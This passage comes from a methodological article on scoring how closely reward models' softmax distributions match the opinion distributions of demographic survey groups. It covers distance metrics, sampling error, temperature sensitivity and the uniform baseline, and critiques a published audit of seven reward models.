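where N is the number of answer choices, not counting refusals. They then averaged over questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In the worry example, the score for the mixed group is 1 − 0.51/3, or 0.83. Elle's version allows any distance in place of W and divides by the largest value that distance can take.

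The team chose Wasserstein distance because it accounts for how far apart answers are on the scale. For example, everyone in a group might say that something matters "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Total variation is 1 for both models, although the first is closer to the group. The alignment score, which uses Wasserstein distance, is 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second.

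The score lies between 0 and 1, but its effective range is narrower. For the mixed group, the worst possible distribution puts everyone at "not at all worried" and still scores 0.37. Putting everyone at "somewhat worried" scores 0.77. The uniform baseline, which gives all four answers the same probability and requires no information about people, scores 0.87, higher than the softmax at T = 1.

A neutral answer can make N − 1 too large a divisor. If four ordered answers have positions 1 to 4 and "neither" sits at 2.5, there are five choices, but the furthest two are only 3 steps apart. Dividing by N − 1, which is 4, would make 0.25 the lowest possible score. It is safer to divide by the distance between the two ends of the scale, which is 3 here.

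Another kind of score compares a model with one person at a time. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* scores each model answer by its distance from a person's answer, then averages the scores over questions and people. Ten models scored between 0.581 and 0.745 on the questions they all answered. Against the mixed group, a model that always answers "somewhat worried" would score 0.77, while one that drew its answers at random from the group's exact distribution would score only 0.66, because its answer would often differ from that of the person it was paired with. A person-level score is therefore a poor test of whether a softmax reproduces a group's shares.

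### The distance that chance alone produces

Suppose a softmax reproduced the true shares of the mixed group exactly. Its distance from a sample of that group would still not be zero, because the sample's shares differ from the true ones. For reasonably large samples, the average distances are approximately

TV ≈ 0.4 × (sum of the standard errors of the shares)

W ≈ 0.8 × (sum of the standard errors of the running totals)

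For 100 respondents from the mixed group, these are 0.066 and 0.097, so the perfect model would have an average alignment score of 0.97. With 1,000 respondents it would score 0.99, and with 18 about 0.92.

Meister and colleagues measured this kind of error in a test where language models wrote 30 sample answers to each question. To see how much of the models' error came from using only 30 answers, they drew 30 from the true human distribution, which gave an average total variation of 0.115. The samples written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, averaged 0.278. A softmax avoids this sampling error because the analyst computes its probabilities directly, but the survey it is compared with still has it.

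Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the error, because a distance can't be negative, so chance differences on one question never cancel those on another. With 500 questions the average score is very precise, but for a perfect model and groups of 100 it would be about 0.97 instead of 1. Small groups therefore tend to look further from a model than they are. To compare groups of different sizes, an analyst can repeatedly draw random samples of the same size from each group and average the scores.

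Sampling error inflates the measured distance most when the true distance is small. When the softmax distribution is far from the group's answers, sampling error is about as likely to shrink the distance as to increase it. Subtracting 0.066 from every total variation distance would therefore overcorrect the large distances.

An analyst can use simulation to check whether chance could explain a distance. The analyst draws 100 answers at random from the softmax distribution, measures how far their shares are from the softmax, and repeats this 1,000 times. In the worry example, the total variation would average about 0.06 and the Wasserstein distance about 0.08. The observed distances of 0.31 and 0.51 are far larger, so the softmax doesn't match the mixed group. If the survey has weights, the number of answers drawn each time should be the effective sample size, such as 84 in the earlier example.

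An analyst can estimate the error from chance without a formula by splitting a group's respondents into two random halves and measuring the distance between the halves' answers. That distance is about twice the distance between the full sample and the true shares, so dividing it by two gives the estimate. The analyst should average the result over many random splits.

The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate an interval around a score. The analyst draws respondents at random from the sample, with replacement, to make a new sample of the same size, then recomputes the score and repeats this many times. With 100 respondents, the 95 percent interval for the mixed group's score on this one question runs from about 0.77 to 0.89. If the same people answered many questions, each person's answers should stay together in every draw, because someone who is unusually worried about one problem may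 be worried about others.

To generalize to questions the survey didn't ask, the analyst has to resample the questions too. Small samples tend to exaggerate distances, and neither kind of resampling removes this bias.

### How the temperature changes the score

In a second group, called the worried group, 70 percent are very worried, 20 percent somewhat worried, 8 percent not very worried and 2 percent not at all worried. The table gives the alignment scores of both groups at three temperatures, using the same four preference scores.

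| | Mixed group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Softmax, T = 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.87 | 0.64 |

The temperature changes the mixed group's score by 25 points out of 100, although the reward model's ranking of the options stays the same. An auditor would report that the model does worse than the uniform baseline for this group at T = 1 but is an excellent match at T = 2.

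Which group is closer also depends on the temperature. At T = 1 the reward model seems closer to the worried group, with a similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the mixed group. At T = 2 it seems closer to the mixed group, with 0.95 compared with 0.82 for the worried group. The two groups tie at a temperature of about 1.34. Total variation gives the same reversal. The distance from the worried group is 0.09 at T = 1 and 0.27 at T = 2, while the distance from the mixed group is 0.31 at T = 1 and 0.14 at T = 2.

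The reversal happens because the groups differ in how much their members agree. A low temperature suits a group with a clear majority for the highest-scoring answer, while a divided group needs a higher one. Comparing groups at a single temperature therefore partly measures how well the sharpness of the softmax matches each group's level of agreement.

Even a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the reward model ranks the group's most common answer first. The mixed group's most common answer is "somewhat worried", but the softmax puts "very worried" first at every temperature. A wrong ranking can also score well. If the four preference scores were in reverse order, so that "not at all worried" came first, a softmax at T = 20 would be almost flat and would score 0.85 against the mixed group, which is higher than the original scores achieve at T = 1.

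*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* studies how prompts change a language model's answers, and distinguishes the size of a change from how much closer it brings the answers to a survey. The same distinction is useful for temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 moves the softmax distribution by 0.38 steps, leaving it 0.37 steps closer to the mixed group and 0.38 steps further from the worried group. This movement doesn't show which group's preferences the reward model matches better, unless the higher temperature comes from evidence about people's choices.

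Meister and colleagues found a case in which the temperature decided whether a model beat the uniform baseline. Averaged over their datasets, the baseline had a total variation of 0.363, where lower is better. GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters had a total variation of 0.550, which fell to 0.273 after the team fitted a temperature. They fitted T on the same human answers that they used for the test, so 0.273 is optimistic. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, fitting a temperature only reduced the distance from 0.495 to 0.469, which was still worse than the baseline. Fitting a temperature can correct a distribution that is too sharp or too flat, but it keeps the scores in the same order even when that order is wrong.

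One temperature may not suit all questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which usually makes their answers more concentrated. On questions where people largely agreed, this training improved the benchmark score by up to 40 points out of 100. The improvement shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions the training made predictions worse. These were not reward models, but a concentrated distribution is scored the same way whatever model produces it.

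### When the closest group is the most divided one

The uniform baseline scores 0.87 against the mixed group and 0.64 against the worried group. It therefore seems much closer to the mixed group's views, even though it gives every answer the same probability. Any model with a nearly flat distribution will show a similar difference.

Meister and colleagues give a real example, a question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable, with the options "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". In Pakistan the shares were 1, 95, 2 and 2 percent, and in Britain they were 39, 9, 47 and 5 percent. A model that gives all four answers equal probability has a total variation distance of 0.70 from Pakistan and 0.36 from Britain. It is closer to Britain because British people were more divided, so the smaller distance doesn't show that the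 model has British views on alcohol.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) showed in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that this explains much of what earlier comparisons had found. They gave 43 language models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey on topics such as income, health insurance and recent births. About 3.2 million people had answered the survey. The models strongly tended to pick the answer labelled "A", so the team asked each question with the answers in many orders and averaged the results.

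After this correction, the models without instruction training gave nearly uniform answers to every question. For example, only a small minority of Americans had given birth in the past year and about half were female, but the models' answers to both questions were close to 50/50. The answers of models with instruction training varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. By KL divergence, all 43 models were closer to the uniform distribution than to the US population or that of any state. GPT-4 was the closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

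The models therefore seemed most aligned with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This spread is usually measured by entropy, −Σ g log g, which is highest when all shares are equal. Dividing by that maximum gives 0.92 for the mixed group and 0.61 for the worried group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a group's alignment with a model rose roughly linearly with the entropy of the group's answers.

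The relation also held on the Pew surveys in OpinionQA when measured with the alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues. Their study reported that models without human-feedback training were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and that all the models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. The groups closest to the models had the most uniform answers among the income, ideology and religion groups, while widowed people and those over 65 had the least uniform answers among the marital-status and age groups. Three models with instruction training followed the pattern on these surveys only after the correction for answer order.

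Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested language models that chose between lettered answers, the newest from 2024, so their results may not carry over to reward models or to newer systems. The mechanism could easily carry over, though, because a softmax at a high enough temperature is nearly uniform whatever the scores are. An analyst can check this by ranking the groups twice, once by their alignment with the reward model and once by their alignment with the uniform distribution. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the reward model ranking is weak evidence about whose opinions the model favours.

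Hu and colleagues build the uniform baseline into their score:

S = 100 × (1 − TV from the model / TV from the uniform distribution)

Both distances are measured from the human answers, so a score of 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a uniform distribution. The formula would divide by zero if people's answers were themselves uniform, so Hu and colleagues instead divide by the uniform distribution's average distance across the whole dataset. They tested 45 language models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten had negative scores.

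For the mixed group, the plain formula gives the worry example −55 at T = 1 and 30 at T = 2. These scores show much more clearly than 0.83 and 0.95 that the first result is worse than knowing nothing and the second is better. But the formula doesn't remove the effect of temperature. With Wasserstein distances, it still puts the worried group ahead at T = 1, by 85 to −28, and the mixed group ahead at T = 2, by 65 to 50.

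### What to report

Anyone who publishes an alignment score should report the temperature and which choices they used to fit it. Applying a softmax to raw reward scores sets T = 1, which should be explained in the same way. Reporting the results at half and twice the fitted temperature also helps. If the ranking of groups reverses within that range, as it does in the worry example, it is too fragile to support a conclusion. All groups should have the same T unless separate evidence supports different values. At T = 0.8 the worried group's score rises to 0.99, and at T = 2 the mixed group's is 0.95, so tuning the temperature to each group would make the reward model look close to both.

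The uniform baseline should appear next to every group's score, because it differs between groups and between sets of questions. In Meister and colleagues' work, its average total variation distance was 0.363 over all the datasets but 0.486 on the international questions alone, where opinions within a country were often lopsided. A distance of 0.45 would therefore be worse than the baseline over all the datasets but better than the baseline on the international questions.

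The answer distribution of the whole population is a more demanding baseline. *Survey Response Generation* shuffles the human answers among respondents, which gives each subgroup roughly this overall distribution. If the mixed and worried groups are equally large and make up the whole population, the overall distribution scores 0.89 against each. A reward model that scores lower predicts the group's answers less well than the overall distribution does.

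We can judge whether a difference in scores is large by comparing it with the distances between the groups themselves. The mixed and worried groups have an alignment score of 0.77 with each other, which is far enough apart that a model could plausibly be close to one and not the other. If two groups score 0.98 with each other, no model's scores against them can differ by more than 0.02. Santurkar and colleagues also used distances between human groups for comparison, and found that each of their 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the nine language models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

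The report should give an interval for the difference between two groups' scores as well as for each score. Both scores depend on the same softmax and the same questions, so they share some errors, and comparing their separate intervals can give the wrong answer. It is better to compute the difference within each bootstrap sample. The report should also give the number of respondents in each group and the distance that chance alone would produce.

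Results for single questions matter because an average of 0.83 can come from 100 questions that all score 0.83, or from 50 that score 0.95 and 50 that score 0.71. The lower scores may all come from one topic or one answer format. For each question, recording whether the reward model's highest-scoring option was the group's most common answer is also useful, since this doesn't depend on the temperature.

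*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) measured how answers to different questions are related, for example whether people who give one answer to the first question tend to give a particular answer to the second. The language-model setups that came closest to people's answers on separate questions were often the worst at reproducing these relationships. A softmax over reward scores treats every question separately, so even if it matched the share of people who gave each answer in a survey, it wouldn't show which combinations of views people hold.

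## A worked audit of seven reward models

Elle's audit runs the whole procedure, from raw scores to a ranking of demographic groups. It found that reward models differ in how closely they match people overall, but mostly match the same groups best. The differences may come from the scale of the scores, and even models that favored no answer over any other could match the same groups best.

### How the audit worked

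Elle chose seven open reward models that did well on RewardBench and were small enough for a university to run: Beaver, Starling, UltraRM, PairRM (the pairwise model from LLM-Blender) and three from OpenAssistant. One of the OpenAssistant models is based on the language model DeBERTa, and the other two are based on Pythia, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The runs took place between March and November 2024 and the paper's references for all seven models date from 2023, so the results describe an older generation of models. At least one, Starling, comes from a project that used AI feedback, so its scores may partly reflect another model's preferences.

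The audit used 493 survey questions from OpinionQA, all with ordered answers, and 60 groups of respondents defined by 12 traits such as age, income and religion. It also used 27,172 questions and another 60 groups from PRISM, a dataset for which more than 1,500 people from around the world talked to chatbots and rated the replies.

Elle left out refusals, showed a numbered menu in every prompt and applied the softmax at T = 1. Elle compared the resulting distributions with each group's answers, using the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA and the Jensen-Shannon distance on PRISM, and converted both distances to alignment scores. Elle then ranked the groups by their alignment with each model and measured how similar the seven rankings were.

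| Reward model | Alignment with all PRISM respondents | Place on OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.930 | 3 |
| Starling | 0.893 | 1 |
| UltraRM | 0.887 | 2 |
| DeBERTa | 0.853 | 4 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.833 | 5 |
| PairRM | 0.809 | 7 |
| Beaver | 0.732 | 6 |

The choice of model affected these scores more than the choice of group did. Elle suggests that more capable models might score higher. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the smaller Pythia model beat Beaver (7 billion parameters) and the larger one beat UltraRM (13 billion).

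### Could the score scale explain the spread?

A difference in scale could produce a spread this large. For the worry scores and the mixed group from the previous section, using the Jensen-Shannon distance as the audit did for PRISM, the alignment score is 0.86 at T = 2 and 0.51 at T = 0.5. A reward model whose scores were all four times as large as another's, but otherwise identical, would therefore score 0.35 lower, which is more than the 0.20 gap between the best and worst models in the audit.

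The paper doesn't report how far apart each model's scores typically were, so we can only infer whether this happened. Scale is a property of the model, so it would affect every group's alignment score and tend to carry over from one dataset to another. Consistent with this, the same three models ranked highest on both OpinionQA and PRISM, and the same two ranked lowest. But the same pattern would appear if some models were simply better at predicting people's answers.

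Reward models outside Elle's audit do differ in scale. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average squared gap between the scores of paired responses of 0.534 for a model based on Gemma and 2.671 for one based on Llama. These correspond to typical gaps of about 0.73 and 1.63. On a menu of two, the softmax would give the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.67 with the first gap and 0.84 with the second.

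Elle has released the code, so an analyst could check whether the spread in alignment scores comes mostly from differences in the scale of the models' rewards. The simplest test is to compute the average entropy of each model's softmax distributions and see whether the models with the flattest distributions have the highest alignment scores. A better test is to fit a temperature for each model on held-out human choices, recompute the table, and see whether most of the spread disappears.

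### What PairRM's scores mean

PairRM only compares two answers at a time, so Elle had to convert its comparisons into a score for each answer. The paper doesn't explain how.

The distribution depends heavily on how PairRM's pairwise comparisons are converted into scores. Suppose an analyst scores each of four options by its average win probability against the others. If PairRM ranked them A, B, C, D and gave the higher-ranked option a win probability of 1 in every pair, the scores would be 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The softmax would turn these into 0.38, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, which looks like a divided population. Averaging the log-odds of winning instead would give A nearly all the probability. Comparing each option with one fixed reply, such as an empty string, would give a third result.

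None of these numbers is an independent score for one answer, so we can't compare PairRM's 0.809 with the other six results until we know how the comparisons became scores.

### What a PRISM group distribution could be

Elle's group distributions are shares of respondents, which works for OpinionQA, where thousands of people answer the same question. In PRISM, as Li and colleagues describe the data, each prompt belongs to one user, and only that user rates the replies. The shares for that person's groups are therefore 100 percent for the favourite reply and zero for the rest, and every other group has no data.

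The published alignment scores are too high for shares of this kind. If one person picks one of four replies, a uniform distribution has an alignment score of 0.26. To reach 0.93, a reward model would have to give the reply each person chose about 99 percent of the probability on nearly every question. No reward model predicts individual choices that well. Lin and colleagues' standard model, for example, matched 73.6 percent of recorded choices between two replies.

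So the PRISM distributions were probably much flatter. They may have been made by dividing each rating by the total. Suppose someone rates four replies 80, 70, 60 and 50, which gives 0.31, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19. Compared with these numbers, a uniform distribution scores 0.93, while the softmax of the worry scores at T = 1 scores only 0.69, even though it has the options in the right order. This method is a guess, but it would produce scores in about the range that Elle reports. If the guess is right, a high score on PRISM mainly reflects a flat softmax. Normalised ratings also aren't shares of people, as the previous section showed.

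### Do the models favour the same groups?

The second finding is that the models' rankings of groups tend to be similar. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Elle concludes that the models share a bias and align best with people from the American South with less formal education.

UltraRM lowers the average. The other six models agree closely with one another, with a mean correlation of about 0.92, but their correlations with UltraRM average about 0.05. The mean over all pairs is lower on PRISM, at about 0.43.

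Elle also reports correlations within each trait:

| Trait | Mean correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Income | 0.91 |
| Political party | 0.83 |
| Age | 0.80 |
| Marital status | 0.79 |
| Political ideology | 0.69 |
| Religion | 0.67 |
| Region | 0.45 |
| Religious attendance | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.42 |
| Ethnicity | 0.30 |
| US citizenship | 0.05 |

The figures for gender and citizenship are less informative than they look, because each trait has only two groups, so any two models either agree completely (a correlation of 1) or disagree completely (−1). Across the 21 pairs of models, a mean correlation of 0.05 means that five models ranked one group first and two ranked the other first. A mean of 0.43 means the split was six to one. If each model ranked the two groups at random, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight.

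### The repeated test statistic

Elle uses a Friedman test, which measures how consistently several judges rank the same items, to check whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance. Elle reports a test statistic of 295.7 for OpinionQA and 295.73 for PRISM.

We can check which dataset the number belongs to. With m judges, k items and a mean correlation r between the judges' rankings, the statistic is

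F = (k − 1)(1 + (m − 1) r)

For seven models, 60 groups and r = 0.67, this gives 59 × 5.02, or 296, so the number fits OpinionQA. The same test on PRISM, where r = 0.43, would give about 211.

The paper describes the PRISM test slightly differently, as a test of differences between the models' reward distributions. Such a test could reach 295.7, since its maximum for seven models and 60 groups is 360. But a copying error is more likely than two different tests on two datasets matching so closely by coincidence. An error probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because with 60 groups any statistic above about 98 is significant at the 0.001 level.

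### Agreement without opinions

The test has a more serious problem. Elle reasons that if the reward models had independent preferences, every group would get a similar average rank. That isn't true of alignment scores, because any nearly flat softmax is closer to the preferences of a divided group than to those of a united one.

Suppose one reward model gives the four worry answers scores of 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, and another gives them the same scores in reverse order.

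| | Mixed group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| First model ("very worried" scores highest) | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Second model ("not at all worried" scores highest) | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Both models rank the mixed group first, so their rankings of the two groups agree perfectly, although they disagree about every pair of answers.

The effect persists with sharper distributions. Suppose a model puts all the probability on one answer, chosen at random for each question. Its average score is 0.60 against groups like the mixed group and 0.55 against groups like the worried group. The first score is higher because answers near the middle of the scale are never very far from a random guess. With enough questions, seven such models guessing independently would rank groups in much the same order, and the Friedman test would give a highly significant result.

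In the audit, moderates rank above both liberals and conservatives, and the very liberal and very conservative are both near the bottom. If the models leaned towards one side in politics, we would expect liberals and conservatives to be at opposite ends of the ranking. Independents also rank above both Democrats and Republicans. The poorest rank first among the income groups, and Catholics and Protestants rank highest among the religious groups. Widowed people and those over 65 rank last in their categories. Santurkar and colleagues had reported the same pattern for language models, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced it to how evenly each group's answers were spread.

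Sample size may add to the effect. Hindus, Buddhists and Orthodox Christians are among the six lowest-ranked groups, and all three have few respondents in American polls. Sampling error tends to increase the measured distance between a small group's answer shares and any model's. According to Elle's abstract, reward models are poorly aligned with several groups. But a low rank may reflect only a small difference in alignment, and for these three groups some of that difference is probably noise.

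None of this rules out a bias shared by the models. To check for one, an analyst would rank the 60 groups by their distance from the uniform distribution and correlate that ranking with each model's. If the six models that agree with one another also correlate with the uniform ranking at about 0.9, their agreement is weak evidence about opinions. UltraRM would then be the interesting case, because it is among the best-aligned models on OpinionQA but ranks the groups differently.

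### Do equal rankings lead to equal training?

Elle argues that rankings matter more than absolute scores because training with any reward model "that encodes the same preference rankings will yield the same outcomes". This is wrong for standard RLHF, which weighs the size of the score gaps against a penalty for drifting from the original language model.

In the earlier RLHF example, training on the worry scores gave frequencies of 0.29, 0.43, 0.26 and 0.015. A second reward model with scores twice as large ranks the answers the same way, but training on its scores gives 0.57, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.001. The chatbot's most common answer changes from "somewhat worried" to "very worried". A developer could cancel this difference by adjusting the penalty's strength, but only because the second set of scores is an exact multiple of the first. For most pairs of reward models with the same ranking, no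 adjustment to the penalty makes the results identical.

The claim does hold for methods that use only the order of the scores. If a developer samples 16 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. The claim also holds if training maximises the score with no penalty.

Even then, the claim is about rankings of responses, while the audit's main result is about rankings of groups. The two models with opposite preferences in the table above rank the groups identically but would train chatbots to give opposite answers. Agreement about which groups fit best is therefore no evidence that two reward models would have the same effect on a chatbot.

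### Steering and stereotypes

The audit also tested whether a prompt could move a reward model's scores towards a chosen group's preferences. Elle put one of three kinds of text before each question: a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait that defines the group, with the answer filled in. Most models were closer to the target group's preferences without the added text.

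The paper reports that steering had almost no statistically significant effects, but it also reports significant differences for all three methods (p < 0.001), with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. These statements are easier to reconcile if the effects are real but tiny, because a large number of comparisons can make even a trivial difference statistically significant.

Despite this result, reward models' scores may still depend on who is asking, because the softmax would cancel the effect of a self-description that raised every option's score by the same amount. The alignment score also combines changes in which answers score highest with changes in how flat the distribution is. Counting how often steering changed the top answer would separate the two.

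For the part of the audit on stereotypes, Elle did use top answers, which requires no softmax and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. One test, BBQ, offers a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one and "unknown". Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score, while the smaller Pythia model tended to prefer it. When Elle left "unknown" out and kept the 15,678 questions where one of the other two answers was correct, Beaver chose the correct one 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It chose the stereotyped answer 55 percent of the time.

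UltraRM did well on BBQ but preferred stereotyped sentences on a second test, StereoSet. The seven models showed no common pattern on either test, and a difference in scale can't explain the lack of one.

### Counting agreement instead

Li and colleagues audited nine other reward models without using a softmax. They also used PRISM, but turned each user's ratings of the replies to a prompt into pairwise comparisons. A reward model agreed with the user on a pair if it gave a higher score to the reply the user rated higher. A group's agreement rate is the share of its members' pairs on which the model agreed with them.

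Like accuracy on pairs, this measure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so there is no temperature to choose. It also suits data in which each prompt has only one judge. The models were newer than Elle's, had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and used bases such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2.

For each trait, the team reports the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates. The table gives the smallest and largest gap among the nine models.

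| Trait | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 |

The gap between the groups a model agrees with most and least grows with the number of groups and shrinks with their size. If a reward model had the same 65 percent chance of agreeing with every group on each pair, sampling noise alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points across ten groups of 100 pairs each, but about 2.5 points across three groups of 1,000 pairs each. Religion has many categories, some of them rare, so its large gaps are partly due to this noise. One model had a gap of 10.1 points for religion that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22), while another had a gap of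 5.8 points for ethnicity that was (p < 0.001).

The significance tests also have a weakness if they treat every pair as independent, because each user supplied many pairs. A user who has unusual taste or rates carelessly affects every pair they supplied. Resampling whole users would give more accurate confidence intervals.

Different groups also judged different replies. If members of one group ask more contentious questions, or more often see replies of nearly equal quality, agreement with them will be lower even if the reward model treats everyone alike. OpinionQA doesn't have this problem, because all the groups answer the same questions. Ties also distort the results, because the formula counts two equally rated replies as a preference for the second. This pulls the agreement rate towards 50 percent for groups that often give equal ratings.

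The method can be adapted to surveys by checking, for each pair of answers, whether the reward model gives the higher score to the one that more members of the group chose. In the worry example, the scores match the worried group's preferences on all six pairs and the mixed group's on five, at every temperature. However, this check counts a near-tie between two answers as much as a wide gap.

Li and colleagues also had chatbots such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, then compared the answers' average scores. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. If two answers to a single question differed by that 0.90, the higher-scoring one would have a 71 percent chance of winning a comparison. But the answers are a chatbot's impression of what each group thinks, and they may differ in style as well as opinion.

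Finally, the team trained two reward models to give such answers more equal scores. The average gap in agreement across the nine traits fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. But both became less accurate on RewardBench, by 3 to 11 points depending on the category. Some of the improvement could come from the lower accuracy, since a reward model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. The average squared difference between the groups' scores also fell by more than 80 percent for both, but that measure depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score would cut it by 75 percent without changing which of two responses scored higher.

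### Dialect

In later work, Elle (2026) compares texts that have the same meaning but use different dialects of English. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American English than to words found only in Standard American English. But they often gave lower scores to full passages of reasoning written in a dialect, and the size of the drop depended on the task and the model.

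This study is about wording rather than opinion, but it matters for audits that score survey answers. OpinionQA's answers are mostly short phrases, such as "a very good thing", and chatbot replies are much longer. If a preference about dialect can reverse between a single word and a full passage, a preference measured on short survey answers may not hold for the replies a reward model scores during training.
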